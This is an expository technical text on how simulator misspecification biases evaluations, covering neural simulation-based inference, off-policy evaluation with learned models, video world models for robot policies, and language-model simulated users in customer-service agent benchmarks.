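In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) studied networks applied to data unlike their training data. Their simplest task uses the same normal model as Kleijn and van der Vaart's example. The simulator draws 100 values with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, then returns the sample's mean and standard deviation. The "real" data come from the same process with extra noise.

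The correct answer depends only on the sample mean, because the simulator's standard deviation is the same whatever the parameter. But the network was trained on simulations in which the sample's standard deviation was always close to 1. The calculated values in the table show how quickly the sample's standard deviation leaves that range as the data get noisier. The last column gives the coverage that a network with no error of its own would achieve.

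| Standard deviation of the extra noise | Typical standard deviation of the data | Distance from the simulations' average, in standard errors | Coverage of the true mean by the exact 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6 | 83% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 17 | 62% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 44 | 37% |

The networks did much worse than the exact posterior. With noise of 2, all three neural methods gave highly inaccurate posteriors, two of which didn't overlap at all. Accuracy declined every time Cannon and colleagues retrained the networks, but the errors were unpredictable, so an analyst could not subtract a known bias.

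They also tested a model of financial volatility and a standard five-parameter benchmark. In the volatility model, they made a stretch of 16 out of 100 time steps more volatile to imitate a market shock in February 2018. In the benchmark, they added noise to the observations. At each of five levels of misspecification, including none, they used 50 observations and measured how much of the simulator's exact posterior the networks' credible regions contained. This comparison isolates the networks' error, because the exact posterior would score perfectly even where it is wrong about the world.

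As misspecification increased, the networks generally became more overconfident and disagreed more with each other. ABC was robust on the normal model and nearly so on the five-parameter benchmark, but it was overconfident on the volatility model, where no method did well at every level. Ensembles helped in most settings but did not fully solve the problem. An alternative training method meant to help networks generalise improved some results and worsened others. An analyst who checked coverage only on simulated data would have missed these failures, because the simulator rarely produces data as extreme as the altered observations.

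Ward and colleagues measured coverage of the true parameters instead, so their results combine both failures. They used 1,000 pairs of observations and known parameters for each of four tasks:

- For a normal model, the data had a variance of 2 instead of the assumed 1.
- For a ten-parameter linear model, they added noise to the observations.
- For an epidemic model, they reduced weekend case counts by 5% and added the missing cases to the following Monday.
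- For a model of tumour growth, they removed cancer cells from the centres of tumours, where cells often die.

Standard neural posterior estimation had lower coverage than the robust alternatives. It occasionally gave the true parameters almost no probability, and these cases distorted the average score so much that Ward and colleagues showed the distribution of scores instead. Both studies plot coverage across all confidence levels rather than reporting a single figure. The epidemic result is more worrying in practice because a 5% reporting delay is a small, ordinary fault.

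### Modelling the simulator's error

Ward and colleagues' remedy, *robust neural posterior estimation*, adds an error model between the simulated and observed summary statistics. For each statistic, the method assigns a 50% prior probability that the simulator models it correctly. If it does, the observed value should lie within about a hundredth of a standard deviation of a simulated one. If not, the error follows a long-tailed distribution that puts half its probability within a quarter of a standard deviation of zero but allows very large errors. The method then draws plausible error-free versions of the observed statistics, gives each to the trained network, and pools the resulting posteriors.

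This gave more conservative coverage than the standard method on all four tasks and tended to put more probability on the true parameters. The pooled posterior isn't always wider than the standard one. In one epidemic example it was much narrower, because the method identified the day-to-day correlation of cases as the only faulty statistic and relied on the other five. That result also suggested that the reporting delay was the cause.

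The error model was itself misspecified in all the tasks, so it doesn't have to be exact. But it assumes the errors don't depend on the parameters, and it works best when only some of the statistics are wrong. In the linear task, where noise affected every statistic, it could not identify the faulty ones.

Methods with error models often cannot reuse one trained network for new observations, as *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) points out. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) addresses this by learning the error model from a set of real observations whose parameters are unknown. It reports more consistent calibration across its benchmarks than competing methods, including one whose posteriors lay near the truth but had the wrong width. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*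 (Kelly and Frazier, 2026) deals with priors that generate extreme simulations. It gives more weight in training to simulations near the real observation and combines this with a robust method, which improved accuracy and calibration over standard methods on two synthetic examples and one real one.

An error model learned without known parameters can't correct every bias. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high, but the simulator is built as if the thermometer were accurate. It can reproduce every reading with a temperature two degrees above the true one. The readings therefore resemble the network's training data, but the credible interval is still two degrees too high. Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, note that a simulator can be well specified in the usual statistical sense and still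 give biased estimates of a physical quantity. They therefore rely on *calibration cases*, real observations for which the true parameters are known.

### Calibrating on real cases with known parameters

Ruhlmann and colleagues train a network on many simulations, then use the calibration cases to learn two corrections. The first converts a real observation into one the simulator might have produced from the same parameters. The second moves the network's output for that converted observation towards the known parameters. The analyst does not need to specify what is wrong with the simulator.

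The tests used 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 calibration cases on a normal model, a pendulum simulated without friction, and two pieces of laboratory apparatus. One laboratory task was to infer the angle of a hatch in a wind tunnel from air pressure, and the other was to infer the colour of a light source and the effect of polarising filters from camera images. The method generally matched or beat the alternatives, and was clearly better on the laboratory tasks when calibration cases were scarce. Every method improved with more cases. A network trained only on the calibration cases failed on the pendulum and the camera-image task even with 1,000 of them, so a flawed simulator can still supply useful information.

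*Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes an earlier method, RoPE, which fine-tunes the network on the calibration cases, then matches a batch of real observations to similar simulated ones and averages the posteriors of the matches. This is valid only if a real observation contains no information about the parameters beyond what is in its simulated counterpart. Ruhlmann and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if the simulator omits a parameter that affects the real data.

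RoPE has also done poorly in recent comparisons. Ruhlmann and colleagues found that its posteriors were too flat on the normal model. Its calibration there looked good with few cases but didn't improve with more, probably because its settings pull the posterior towards the prior. An interval from the prior alone can have correct coverage on average while adding no information. *MA-SBI* (2026) tested RoPE on the five-parameter benchmark with 500 calibration cases, and it did worse than no correction. A classifier could distinguish its posteriors from the correct ones about 90% of the time, where 50% would mean they were indistinguishable. Increasing the test observations from 12 to 200 reduced this to about 86%. These results may understate RoPE's performance, since both papers propose competing methods and *MA-SBI* had to rebuild RoPE from its published description.

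Another approach keeps the network's posterior but changes the rule for turning it into an interval. Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, use calibration cases to learn how much posterior density the network typically assigns to each parameter value when that value is true. Their confidence region includes every value whose density isn't unusually low by this standard. For example, if the network consistently assigns too little density to the true temperatures of very hot stars, the threshold for high temperatures is lower.

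With enough calibration cases, the region has the stated coverage at every parameter value, not just on average. A poor posterior makes the region larger but not invalid. In one astronomical example, nominal 90% credible regions almost never contained the true values for large ranges of stellar properties because the training stars were selected in a biased way. After the adjustment, coverage was close to 90% throughout.

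The guarantee requires the calibration cases to come from the same physical process as the new observations, though the mix of parameter values may differ. A laboratory can meet this condition by setting the hatch to a known angle and measuring the pressure. The developer of the refund assistant would find this harder, because if the simulated customers have a parameter for patience, no log records its true value for a real customer.

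## Environment models learned from logged data

The developer's logs record what the earlier assistant did and what happened next, but not how patient each customer was. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. *Off-policy evaluation* uses logs like these to estimate, without running a new policy, how it would perform. The new policy is called the *evaluation policy*, and the one that produced the logs is called the *behaviour policy*.

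Researchers usually describe the problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of steps, its *return* is the sum of its rewards, and the *horizon* is the maximum length of a trajectory. The goal is to estimate the evaluation policy's average return. If a conversation's return is 1 when the assistant grants a forbidden refund and 0 otherwise, the average return is the failure rate, and the developer wants an upper bound on it. In most research, rewards are given for success, so researchers look for a lower bound.

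*Importance sampling* solves the problem without a model of the environment. It multiplies the return of each logged trajectory by a weight:

ρ = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_L|s_L) / π_b(a_L|s_L)].

Here π_b(a|s) and π_e(a|s) are the probabilities that the behaviour and evaluation policies take action a in state s, and L is the number of steps. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. The average weighted return is unbiased if the behaviour policy has a nonzero probability of taking each action that the evaluation policy might take.

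The drawback is variance. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the evaluation policy chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, so the average squared weight grows by 4% per step and reaches about 50 after 100 steps. Five thousand logged trajectories then provide roughly as much information as 100 trajectories from the evaluation policy.

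### Bootstrapping a learned model

A learned simulator can make better use of scarce data. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) combined the bootstrap with a learned model, a method they call model-based bootstrapping. Each round resamples whole trajectories and refits a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each state and action. It then runs the evaluation policy in that model and records the average return. After 2,000 rounds, the 100th lowest average is the 95% lower bound.

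Because every round refits the model, the bound accounts for fitting error as well as Monte Carlo error. Hanna and colleagues identify two remaining sources of bias. The first is missing data. If the logs contain no example of an action in some state, the model needs an assumption about what would follow, and more logs help only if the behaviour policy sometimes takes that action there. The second is misspecification, which more logged trajectories cannot remove.

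### How errors accumulate

A small error in a transition model can become a large error in the return, because the simulator applies the model at every step. Suppose a conversation has a 0.2% chance of failing at each step, but the model's estimate is 0.1%. If the chance of failure per step is q, the chance of at least one failure in L steps is 1 − (1 − q)^L.

| Steps | Failure rate in the model | Failure rate in reality | Gap (points) |
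|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 23.3 |

Ten thousand simulated conversations of 100 steps each would give an interval of about 8.9% to 10.1% for the share of conversations with a failure, far below the true 18.1%. A check of the model's one-step predictions could easily miss the problem. In 1,000 held-out steps, the model predicts one failure and two occur on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

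The example is mild in that the model's error is the same at every step. In practice, an early mistake can also lead the simulation into states that the logs rarely contain, where the model is less accurate.

### A bound on the bias

Hanna and colleagues derived a limit on how large the bias can be:

|V̂ − V| ≤ 2√2 · L · r_max · √( E[ ρ log( p(H) / p̂(H) ) ] ).

V is the evaluation policy's average return in reality, and V̂ is its average return in the model. L is the horizon, and the reward at each step ranges from zero to r_max. H is a trajectory from the behaviour policy, E is the average over such trajectories, and ρ is the importance weight of H. p(H) and p̂(H) are the probabilities of H when the evaluation policy runs in reality and in the model. The weighted average under the root equals the KL divergence between the distributions of the evaluation policy's real and simulated trajectories.

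Hanna and colleagues advise against subtracting this limit from the bootstrap's lower bound, because the limit is so loose that subtracting it would remove the model's advantage over importance sampling. They use it to show when bias is likely to be large. In the 100-step example, the KL divergence is only about 0.035. But with a reward of 1 for a failure, L · r_max is 100, and the formula limits the bias to 53 failures per conversation when at most one can occur. The limit is this loose because L · r_max allows for the maximum reward at every step, and no real trajectory comes close to that.

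Some of this looseness is avoidable. The return in the example can't exceed 1, and replacing L · r_max with 1 reduces the limit to 53 percentage points. Standard inequalities also allow a constant four times smaller, which reduces the limit to 13 points. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can rely on its world model, instead sums the errors over the steps. The error at each step is the error in the expected reward, plus the error in the transition probabilities times the spread of the model's predicted future returns. The sum here is 9.5 points, close to the actual gap of 8.6.

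All these calculations use the true failure chance of 0.2% per step, which the developer doesn't know. Hanna and colleagues suggest estimating the divergence from the model's prediction errors on logged steps, reweighted to resemble the new policy's behaviour. For continuous states, this still leaves an unknown constant that depends on how random the environment is. The reweighting also works only if the log includes the actions the new policy would take.

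### Two tests with known answers

Hanna and colleagues tested their method on two tasks where they could calculate the true return from a million runs of the evaluation policy. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must reverse up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb another, and it loses a point at each step. The behaviour policy acts at random, while the evaluation policy reaches the goal in about 35 steps. If the logs had no example of an action in some state, the model kept the car where it was, which is pessimistic because each extra step loses a point.

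A 95% lower bound should exceed the true return at most 5% of the time. In tests on 400 newly generated sets of logs for each amount of data, the model-based bounds exceeded it much less often than that, except when the logs contained only two trajectories. As the data grew, the model-based bounds also became tighter than bounds from importance sampling alone.

The other task, CliffWorld, tests misspecification directly. An agent moves past cliffs towards a goal, and its motion follows linear equations with random noise. Hanna and colleagues fitted one model with linear regression, which can reproduce this motion. In a second model, they replaced the positions and velocities with their squares and cubes, so it could not reproduce the motion. They repeated the test 100 times for each amount of data. With the second model, the lower bound quickly converged to a value that was too low.

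The error rate was still close to or below the permitted 5%. A lower bound counts as an error only when it is above the true return, so this model's pessimism reduced the error rate. If the wrong model had made the cliffs seem less dangerous than they were, more data could have pushed the error rate towards 100%. A low error rate for a one-sided bound is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle misspecification, unless the tests include models that overestimate the return. A 5% error rate estimated from 100 repetitions is also uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction.

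### When the logs lack the new policy's actions

*Action coverage* is the extent to which logged data include the actions that the evaluation policy would take. It is separate from an interval's coverage of the true value. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) investigated how much action coverage the bootstrap needs. Its theorems concern models that use the observed frequencies of rewards and next states directly, so the model class adds no bias.

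A 95% bootstrap interval has approximately 95% coverage in large samples if rewards are bounded, the logs come from independent draws, and every state and action that the evaluation policy can reach has at least some fixed probability of appearing in each draw. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of logged steps. The minimum-probability condition almost never holds in environments with continuous states or actions, such as most robotics tasks.

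Research on importance sampling commonly uses a weaker condition. Some pairs of states and actions can be arbitrarily rare in the logs, as long as the evaluation policy visits each pair at most a fixed number of times as often as it appears there. Kostrikov and Nachum proved that this condition is not enough to make the estimate a smooth function of the data. The model uses a default assumption about an action's consequences until the action appears in the logs. The first appearance replaces that default with a single observation, so the estimated return can jump. The usual proofs that the bootstrap works require smoothness, so they don't apply under this condition, but the result doesn't prove that every bootstrap interval fails.

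Regularisation restores smoothness by blending the observed frequencies with the default. If a state and action make up a share d of the data, the blended probability of next state s′ is

[d × observed probability of s′ + κ × default probability of s′] / (d + κ),

where κ is a positive constant that sets the default's influence. Kostrikov and Nachum proved that bootstrap intervals are then valid in large samples whatever the action coverage, but for the regularised return instead of the true one. Suppose an action leads to failure 10% of the time and makes up 1% of the data, while the default assumes it never fails. With κ = 0.01, the blended failure chance converges to 5%. A bootstrap interval can correctly describe the uncertainty around the return implied by that 5% and still miss the return implied by the true 10%.

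Kostrikov and Nachum's experiments show both sides of this trade-off. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid where its moves have random results. The logs came from the evaluation policy with random actions mixed in 20% of the time, so the relevant actions were well represented. Over 200 random data sets, the intervals' coverage approached the intended level as the logs grew but was far too low with fewer than 50 episodes. To widen the intervals, Kostrikov and Nachum added two copies of every record, one with a slightly higher reward and one with a slightly lower reward. This brought coverage close to the intended level, usually a little above. They chose the size of the adjustment because it worked well in their test environments, so it might not suit others.

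Kostrikov and Nachum also ran tests on simulated robots with continuous movements, using neural networks and five random seeds per setting. Without regularisation, the model-based intervals diverged. With regularisation, the intervals were more stable, but some missed the true return, as in the HalfCheetah running task. They attribute these misses to bias from strong regularisation.

### Combining a model with importance sampling

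The *weighted doubly robust* estimator uses importance sampling to correct a model's predictions. For n logged trajectories and undiscounted rewards, it is

V̂ = Σᵢ Σₜ [ wᵢₜ (rᵢₜ − q̂ᵢₜ) + wᵢ,ₜ₋₁ v̂ᵢₜ ].

The reward at step t of trajectory i is rᵢₜ. The model's prediction for the total reward from that step onward is q̂ᵢₜ if the agent takes the logged action, and v̂ᵢₜ if it follows the evaluation policy. The weight wᵢₜ is the trajectory's importance weight up to step t, divided by the sum of all trajectories' weights at that step. Before the first action, every trajectory has a weight of 1/n.

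To see how the correction works for a single decision, suppose the earlier assistant approves similar refund requests at random 20% of the time, and the new one approves them 50% of the time. If 10% of approvals and no refusals are forbidden, the new assistant's true failure rate is 5%. The model wrongly predicts that 6% of approvals are forbidden, which gives a failure rate of 3%. Each logged approval has an importance weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The correction is therefore 0.2 × 2.5 × (10% − 6%), or 2 points, which raises the estimate from 3% to the true 5%. The corrected estimate would still be 5% if the model predicted any other share of forbidden approvals.

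The correction works only if the logs contain enough approvals. If the earlier assistant had approved 1% of requests, 1,000 logged requests would include about ten approvals, each with a weight of 50. About one of the ten would be a forbidden refund, and one more would raise the estimated failure rate by five points. The model can reduce this variance but can't replace the missing data. If the earlier assistant had never approved a refund, the correction would have no data to use.

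Hanna and colleagues used this estimator in place of the model's average return in their bootstrap. If the logged data cover the relevant actions adequately, a misspecified model does not bias the bounds in the long run. In CliffWorld, however, the doubly robust bound with the wrong model was looser than the importance sampling bound until the data set was large. The estimator is also initially biased towards the behaviour policy's return, because when the logs contain only one trajectory, its normalised weight is always 1. This bias shrinks as the logs grow.

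The analyst must also know the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Medical records, for example, show which treatments doctors chose, but not the probability that they would have chosen others. Hanna and colleagues say that when these probabilities are unknown, a model-based bootstrap may be the only way to obtain an interval, and it brings back the risk of model bias. They recommend the doubly robust method when model quality is unknown, and importance sampling with concentration inequalities when safety requires a strict guarantee and enough data are available. Concentration inequalities bound the probability that the average of a finite sample is far from its expected value.

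### Video models as robot simulators

Researchers now use *video world models* to evaluate policies for robots and cars. The model takes camera images and a planned action and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to the generated images with another action, and the cycle continues until a person or a vision-language model judges whether the task succeeded. This saves a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one robot evaluation in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human labour.

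Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested this approach on OpenVLA, a robot policy that had also supplied some of the world model's training data. They then added random noise to its actions to create policies unlike those in the training data. They compared the world model's results with those from LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, so the gaps below exclude any difference between LIBERO and a real robot.

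| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "Spatial" tasks | 91% | 69% | −22 |
| Original, "Object" tasks | 72% | 56% | −16 |
| Original, "Goal" tasks | 56% | 28% | −28 |
| Original, "Long" tasks | 47% | 16% | −31 |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% | +41 |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% | +22 |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% | +12 |

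The world model underestimated the familiar policy's success rate and overestimated those of the unfamiliar ones. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that it tends to generate false successes for unusual actions. They emphasise that it ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But the simple average of the original policy's four results is 67% in LIBERO and only 42% in the world model, where the least noisy version scored 50%. That 50% has a standard error of 15 points, so the world model couldn't reliably distinguish two policies whose actual success rates were nearly 60 points apart.

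This is a problem of action coverage, as Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) also argue for driving in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. Most world models learn from actions that human drivers or existing policies chose, so a new policy may take actions whose consequences rarely appear in the training data. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video. Another survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), notes that researchers usually measure a model's uncertainty on data like its training data, and recommends checking it again after each policy update.

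### Accurate rankings and inaccurate rates

Many recent studies summarise the agreement between simulated and real success rates with a Pearson correlation. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.989 for robot policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 real sessions. But the correlation stays the same if every simulated rate is shifted by the same amount or rescaled by the same positive factor. If four policies have real success rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and a simulator gives 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%, the correlation is 1.

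A correlation based on a few policies is also uncertain. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares simulated and real-vehicle tests of six versions of a driving policy. It reports that both kinds of test rank the versions in the same order, with correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. (The correlations are presumably negative because the two scores run in opposite directions.) If the six versions are treated as a random sample, the standard 95% interval for the magnitude of the −0.88 correlation runs from 0.24 to 0.99. Successive versions of one policy are also likely to resemble each other more than they resemble a new design.

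*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports more than 1,600 real trials on two-armed robots, the most of any of these studies. It compares real and simulated results for eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with human judges scoring eight-second videos. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones.

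Choromanski and colleagues also changed the background and added unfamiliar objects, then recreated the scenes with real props. For their strongest policy, the correlation across these changes was 0.86, and the simulated success rates were again too low. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos, and contact with small objects was hard to simulate.

Other world models err in the opposite direction. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on real robots, though each comparison used only five real trials per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares world models with a physics simulator in 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The straight line fitted to the baseline results predicts 8.7% success for a policy that never succeeds, because the generated videos sometimes show a robot completing a task after a failed grasp.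 Further training on alternative actions reduced the average absolute error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The improved model's average signed error was only 0.4 points because overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled, so the error for a single policy could be much larger.

The rate of invented successes varies widely between models. *MiraBench* (2026) altered prompts so that the robot should fail, and human annotators checked whether the generated video showed it succeeding anyway. Among about 30 labelled videos per model, the robot succeeded in 60% from one model, 38% from another and none from a third.

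Making a model more pessimistic doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that training on new failures reduced one model's optimism by 12.4 points but lowered its predictions for successful actions as well as failed ones. Tuning a simulator until its average success rate looks right could therefore make it worse at telling good actions from bad ones.

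A learned simulator can also be wrong about why a policy fails, and its success rates may not show this. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models on five policies, with the RoboTwin simulator as the reference. The models' estimates of how often policies made planning and execution mistakes were off by 15.9 to 33.5 points on average. The model whose success rates correlated best with the reference had correlations of 0.597 for success, 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. These correlations were calculated separately for each task and then averaged, so they are not directly comparable with the figures near 0.98 above. For the refund assistant, a similar simulator might give roughly the right overall failure rate but a badly wrong rate of forbidden refunds.

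### Following actions over time

A simulated world can look realistic on video and still respond incorrectly to a policy. Oefinger and colleagues gave two driving models, Vista and Epona, 400 clips with a commanded manoeuvre for each. Vista scored better on two standard measures of video quality, but its videos showed the commanded manoeuvre only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona. Random choice among the eight manoeuvres would give 12.5%. On average, Vista's simulated car stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for up to 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for up to 3.2. These times are approximate because the tool that recovered the paths from video had an average error of 0.77 metres even on real clips.

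Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about robot arms. They took 324,000 short simulated segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition, joined them into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each, and had people compare the outcomes with real trials. A model's value as an evaluator depended mainly on whether it followed the robot's actions over a long episode, and less on how realistic its short clips were.

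Tests that avoid this feedback loop can make a simulator look better. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model receives a recorded sequence of real actions, so the policy never has to react to a mistake in the generated video. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports that a driving policy made the same stop-or-go decision on real images and their simulated versions in 99.0% of frames. If disagreements were independent from frame to frame, the chance of at least one in 100 frames would be 63%. Disagreements probably cluster, which would lower that chance, but the 99.0% alone doesn't show how often a whole drive would end differently.

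Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a world model, from realistic video up to a demonstrated correlation between simulated and real results. The intermediate levels require the model to respond to actions, to have declared limits within which its results are valid, and to let developers tell the simulator's failures from the policy's. The correlation required at the highest level would support a choice between policies, but a claim about one policy's failure rate also needs real trials that measure the difference between the simulated and real rates.

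Developers can still use world models to find individual failures and then check them. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards and watched for unsafe behaviour. In one, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard. They recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour, which confirmed the failures regardless of the simulator's bias. The share of such scenes that produce a failure doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the scenes for their hazards.

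## Language models as simulated users

In the running example, the developer fits the simulated customers to the company's own logs. Many developers skip this step and simply instruct a general-purpose language model to play the customer. Either way, the result is a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the human in a test of an AI system. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used test of this kind, with 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task has four steps:

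1. The simulated user receives an instruction that the agent can't see. It might say to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and to choose whichever saves more money if only one of these is possible.
2. The user and the agent take turns writing messages. The agent has a written company policy, and it can look up and change orders with software tools that the user can't see.
3. The user ends the conversation with a stop signal.
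4. A program compares the final database with the one correct final state, and checks that the agent gave the user any information the task requires. The agent succeeds only if both checks pass.

The automatic check is fast and consistent, but it works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore revised the instructions after trial runs until they found no ambiguity. A customer who gives up or changes the request halfway through doesn't fit this design. The check can also miss a policy violation along the way, such as processing a return without the required confirmation. The check would suit the refund assistant better, because a forbidden refund leaves a record in the database.

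### What an error bar includes

Four things can change the success rate in such a test, and the usual error bars include only the first one or two.

| Source of variation | Spread over repeated runs | Standard error with tasks as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the messages of the agent and the user | Included | Included |
| Choice of tasks | Not included | Included |
| Model and prompt that play the user | Not included | Not included |
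| Real people instead of a model | Not included | Not included |

The choice of tasks matters because tasks differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-4o, the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded in 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks. Averaged across tasks, its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task was just under 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, that figure would be 2%.

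Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the user model in *Lost in Simulation*. They kept GPT-4o as the agent, ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each of four user models, and reported the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Model playing the user | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
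| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

These standard deviations imply a standard error of about 1.5 points for a three-run average, if the 115 tasks are the only ones of interest. If the tasks are a sample of shop requests in general, the standard error is about 3.7 points. Neither figure includes the effect of changing the user model, which moved the result by up to 8.9 points.

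That difference is probably not due to chance alone. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 16 points, even when adjusted for picking the largest of six possible differences. The interval is wide because each model had only three runs. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether the difference arose because Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable user or because the tasks were already in its training data.

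### Eighteen tasks with real people

Seshadri and colleagues also replaced the simulated user with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then chose three tasks at each possible success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Each participant attempted four of these 18 tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, 4.8 points below its 50% success rate with simulated users on the same tasks. The simulated rate is 50% because the selection took equal numbers of tasks at each level of simulated success. The 67.8% rate for all 115 tasks is not comparable, because the selected tasks are harder on average. Small changes to the simulated user's prompt, such as asking for less politeness or adding a name and city, gave averages between 46.7% and 55.6% on the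 selected tasks, so the 4.8-point difference is weak evidence of overall bias.

Larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks at the 60% level, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The average gap across the six levels, ignoring direction, was 15.1 points. If the levels have roughly equal weight, the simulated user must also have been too optimistic at nearly all the other levels, by about 10 points on average. A company whose customers mostly bring moderately difficult requests could therefore face an error much larger than 4.8 points.

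Part of the gap at the extremes is regression to the mean. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so a task with no successes in five runs may have a true rate well above zero. If the tasks' true rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a task with no successes in five runs would have an expected rate of 14%, and a task with five successes would have one of 86%. This would explain nearly half of the 30.8-point gap on the hardest tasks but only about 3 of the 21 points at the 60% level, so the overestimate at that level is more convincing. New simulated runs on the chosen tasks, with the original difficulty levels kept, would have removed the problem.

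The same noise affects a finding about prompts. When Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated user to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level, and they concluded that difficulty estimates are sensitive to prompting. But if the true rates are evenly spread, chance alone would move about 11 tasks.

The simulated user matched some groups of real users less closely than others. The success rate was 50.6% for White speakers of Standard American English, with an average gap of 11.7 points, and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 20.3 points. The difference in success remained after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Race and dialect coincided in the sample, so the study cannot separate their effects.

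Chance can inflate the average gaps for small groups, because the averages ignore the direction of each error and so chance errors don't cancel. A group of 40 people provides about 27 conversations per difficulty level, few enough that even a perfect simulated user could show a gap of up to about 8 points. The gaps for participants aged 18–34 ranged from 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers to 18.9 for African American Vernacular English speakers and Indian participants, so a substantial part of each could be noise.

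As with video world models, a success rate may not show whether an agent fails for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated user. They attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user alone and 24% to the agent alone. With the simulated user, they attributed 40% to the user alone and 49% to the agent alone. If the refund assistant's tests had the same problem, fixing the failures seen in simulation might reduce the real failure rate much less than expected.

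### A comparison on all 165 tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison in March with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They recruited 451 people in the United States, collected three conversations for each of the 165 τ-bench tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. This design avoids comparing different sets of tasks. It also reduces regression to the mean, because each task's difficulty is its average success rate across all the simulated users rather than across one model's five runs.

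The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with a simulated user, an overestimate of up to 14.2 percentage points. Most of the general-purpose models gave success rates above the human one, but the four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation gave rates below it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to difficulty in following complex instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

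The human rate may be somewhat high. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which a language model judged that participants had followed their instructions and made a reasonable effort. This filter removes bad data, but it may also remove the careless or confused behaviour that makes real customers difficult.

Success rates differed between the groups of participants by an average of 8.1 points across difficulty levels, again ignoring direction. This difference is a useful measure of noise. For 24 of the 31 simulated users, the average gap from people was between 8 and 15 points, so much of it could be chance. The largest gap, for GPT-3.5-turbo, was 33.9 points, far more than chance would explain.

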